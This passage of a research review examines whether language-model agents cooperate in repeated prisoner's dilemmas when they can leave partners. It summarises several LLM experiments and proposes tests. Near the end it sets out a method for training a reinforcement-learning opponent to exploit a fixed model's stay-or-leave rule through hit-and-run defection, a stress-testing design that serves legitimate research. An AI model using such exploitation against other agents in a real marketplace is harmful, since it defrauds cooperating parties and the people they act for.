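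With more actions to choose from, agents can adjust more finely how much they give up in the opening rounds. In Berker and Conitzer's example, two agents who choose the same action each earn 4, 5 or 8, depending on the action. An agent can get 14 by deviating when the other chooses the best action, a gain of 6. With a single opening round at 4, each agent gives up only 4, which is too little to offset that gain. Adding a round at 5 raises the loss to 7, which is enough. Two rounds at 4 would also be enough, but each agent would give up 8.

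It can be hard to find the combination of opening rounds that achieves deterrence with the smallest loss of payoff. Suppose the agents could give up 6, 10 or 15 in each opening round, and deterrence required a total of at least 29. No combination totals exactly 29, so they would have to give up 30. Berker and Conitzer prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. It is manageable when the payoffs are small whole numbers, and a fast approximation can come as close to the best answer as desired. Fleischmann and colleagues find that the problem is also hard in general when the two sides have different payoffs, but manageable if the agents aim for the highest total payoff.

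A population may not settle on the opening that gives up the least payoff, even if that opening is known. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies populations in which sequences that earn more become more common, and finds that these populations are more likely to settle on openings that are longer than necessary.

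Their formula for competition with permanent defectors shows why. Suppose the only other agents defect T times and then cooperate. With the trading payoffs, these cooperators gain on the defectors when there are fewer than

2(r + r² + … + r^T) − 2

defectors for each of them. At r = 0.9 this gives:

| Opening defections | Share of cooperators needed to start growing | Average payoff if all agents do this |
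|---|---|---|
| 1 | No share is enough | 2.80 |
| 2 | 41% | 2.62 |
| 3 | 26% | 2.46 |
| 4 | 19% | 2.31 |
| 5 | 16% | 2.18 |

A longer opening wastes more once everyone follows it, but it helps cooperation get started because it delays the round in which a cooperator earns nothing from a permanent defector and makes exploiting cooperators less profitable.

In this model, however, when two agents' actions disagree, they start over as if each had met the same strategy again. Cooperators therefore can't find one another by leaving defectors, so the shares in the table are a poor guide to a marketplace where agents change partners.

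A better test of whether agents can learn these rules would combine random rematching with the theory's conditions. It would use several hundred learning agents, end partnerships by chance with r = 0.9, hide all past behaviour from strangers, and let agents distinguish at least the first three rounds. If the agents learned the two-round opening, their average payoff should approach 2.62. Another version could misreport 5% of actions to test robustness to mistakes, which Leung and Turrini left for later work.

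### Language models that can end a game

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) let language models leave a repeated prisoner's dilemma after any round. They tested three small open models: Qwen3 14B, Phi-4 reasoning and Cogito 14B. Six copies of the same model played in each tournament, and the two actions had neutral names. The prompt gave payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but the paper's payoff table lists 5, 3, 0 and −1.

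An agent that ended a match moved on to its next opponent. Each agent had a limited number of rounds for the whole tournament, too few to play every match to its maximum length, so leaving a defector saved rounds for better partners.

The researchers compared three tournaments. In the first, agents played all the others and tried to get the highest personal score. In the second, they belonged to two teams of three, played only the other team, and tried to get the highest team score. In the third, they belonged to teams but played everyone, and tried to do both. The table shows how often the agents cooperated over all rounds, with first-round rates in brackets.

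| Model | No teams | Teams, rivals only | Teams, all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
| Phi-4 | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| Cogito | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

Tonini and Galke conclude that combining repeated interaction with competition between teams increases cooperation, at least for Qwen3 and Phi-4. Much of the increase came from matches between teammates. The prompts also gave agents different goals in the three tournaments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teams.

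The paper doesn't isolate the effect of leaving, because all three tournaments allowed it. It also doesn't report how often agents left or what their partners had done beforehand. The schedule prevented assortment, because each agent met each of its opponents once. Defectors therefore didn't accumulate in a matching pool, and cooperators that stayed together still had to play their other opponents later.

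The language models generally cooperated more in the first round than over the whole match, whereas the Q-learning agents learned to defect first and cooperate later. Hit-and-run agents, which defect and then leave, could therefore easily exploit a population of these language models.

### Lasting and changing partners

People are more willing to cooperate with a partner they will meet again, and an agent that understands repeated games should be too. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compared five small open models with people in an experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues (2022). The games lasted 100 rounds, with either the same partner throughout or changing partners, and the payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0.

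| | Cooperation with the same partner | Cooperation with changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |

Falcon 7B cooperated in more than 87% of rounds in both versions, and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more when partners changed. Only Gemma's cooperation clearly dropped, as the human players' did, but the drop was small.

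This is weak evidence about any one model, because each appears to have played only one game of 100 rounds in each version. The version with changing partners also withheld the history of play and used an opponent without memory, so its results can't be attributed to changing partners alone. Qwen's opponents always cooperated, so the experiment doesn't show how Qwen would have responded to a defector.

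*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) also finds that language models match human cooperation rates poorly. It gives a range of 20% to 50% for people in prisoner's dilemma studies, but each of its twelve language models cooperated either far more often than that or not at all. A simple reinforcement learner was within the human range, cooperating in 42% of rounds. However, several of the rates for Qwen3 and Phi-4 in Tonini and Galke's tournaments were also within it, so the results depend on how researchers set up the game.

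The indifference to changing partners may also be limited to small models. In *CoopEval*, which included larger and newer models, cooperation fell sharply when partners changed every round.

### Recognising a bad partner

To follow Out-for-Tat, an agent has to respond differently to cooperators and defectors. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested this with five small open models in 30-round games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The opponents were computer programs. Some were generous and helped sustain mutual cooperation, while others were extortionate and exploited a cooperative partner.

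The three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, cooperated an average of 29 percentage points more with generous opponents than with extortionate ones. The difference was 53 points for Qwen3-8B, 33 for a small DeepSeek model and only 2 for Olmo.

The other two models, which answered directly, made almost no distinction on average. Llama 3.1 8B was 28 points more likely to cooperate after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. The games had no option to leave, and Llama's behaviour gives no reason to think it would have used one.

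The reasoning models had a different weakness. In one example, Qwen3 assumed that its opponent would cooperate with probability p. It calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, and chose to defect because the second amount is always higher. This reasoning is correct for a single round, but it ignores how the opponent will respond in the next.

The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt reminding models that maximising the payoff in a single round may not give the highest total. The gap between Qwen3's cooperation with generous opponents and with extortionate ones rose from 53 to 80 points. The reminder didn't help the directly answering model they tried it on. Qwen3 could evidently recognise a bad partner better than it did unprompted, so testing what models can do doesn't establish how they will behave on a marketplace.

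Jung and colleagues also had the models play single rounds with strangers who had a public score. The reasoning models cooperated 53 points more with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the others 37 points more. But telling the models that future opponents would see their choice raised cooperation by only 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 in the others. The models responded much more to a stranger's record than to the effect of their choice on their own record. If agents on a marketplace do the same, records will help them avoid defectors but do less to deter defection.

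### Moving to a group without sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents chose between groups instead of partners. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Both groups multiplied contributions by 1.6, but in one group members could then pay to reward or punish one another.

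| Model | Choices of the group with sanctions | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 28% | 69% |
| o1-preview | 48% | 51% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70% | 30% |

o1-mini's behaviour resembles what the first view predicts when defectors can escape punishment. One explanation it generated for its choice was that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing there would maximise its own payoff.

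But reasoning doesn't always lead to this result. With medium reasoning, o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions and always contributed more than 5 tokens, though it averaged only about 11. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning come from single runs. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

Choosing a group also differs from choosing whether to keep a partner. The researchers changed the agents' visible identities every round, so an agent couldn't stay with particular cooperators or avoid particular defectors.

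### A test for current models

A limited search in October 2026 found no experiment that gave frontier models released in 2026 the option to leave or choose partners. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested recent commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20, but each model played ten-round games against a copy of itself. It is therefore unclear whether deployed models follow Out-for-Tat unprompted.

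A direct test could put such a model in the marketplace from the trading example, at r = 0.9, with programmed cooperators and defectors. The prompt would explain the payoffs and the option to leave without suggesting when to use it. The main measure would be how much more often the model chose to leave after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated. The difference would be 100 percentage points for perfect Out-for-Tat and 0 for always staying or always leaving.

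Two comparisons would show how the option to leave affects cooperation. In one, nobody could leave. In the other, the computer would separate pairs at random, as often as they separated in the main test. If the model cooperated more when it could choose whom to leave than under random separation, the choice itself would matter, not just the change of partner. The researchers would also need to try several wordings of the prompt, given how much one sentence changed Qwen3's behaviour.

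### Opponents trained to exploit the rule

The Q-learning agents all tried to earn as much as they could from one another, and some learned to exploit cooperators. But they all learned at the same time, so the exploited agents could adapt. A company could instead train an agent against copies of a widely used model whose behaviour stays the same.

If that model followed a stay-or-leave rule perfectly, the payoffs would already show whether exploiting it was worthwhile. Suppose the trained opponent goes through the opening rounds, defects as soon as its partner cooperates, and then leaves. At r = 0.9, the average payoffs per round are:

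| Opening defections under the rule | Agents that follow the rule | Trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 2.20 |

A trained opponent should learn to cooperate with agents that defect in the first two rounds. If the agents cooperate immediately, even if they always leave defectors, it should instead learn hit-and-run, which means defecting and then moving on to a new partner.

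A language model is unlikely to follow any rule this exactly. It might accept an excuse for a defection, or fail to notice that part of a job is filler. A trained opponent could find such weaknesses by trial and error. The extortionate opponents in *SODE* followed fixed programs, so they had no way to do this.

To test whether a model's stay-or-leave rule can be exploited, researchers could keep the model unchanged and use reinforcement learning to train an opponent against it, rewarding the opponent only for its own total payoff. The opponent should be able to send messages and leave at any time, as it could in a real marketplace. The rule fails if the opponent earns more than an agent that follows the rule. If the opponent earns less, the researchers should repeat the training several times from different starting points, since one unsuccessful opponent doesn't rule out a better one.
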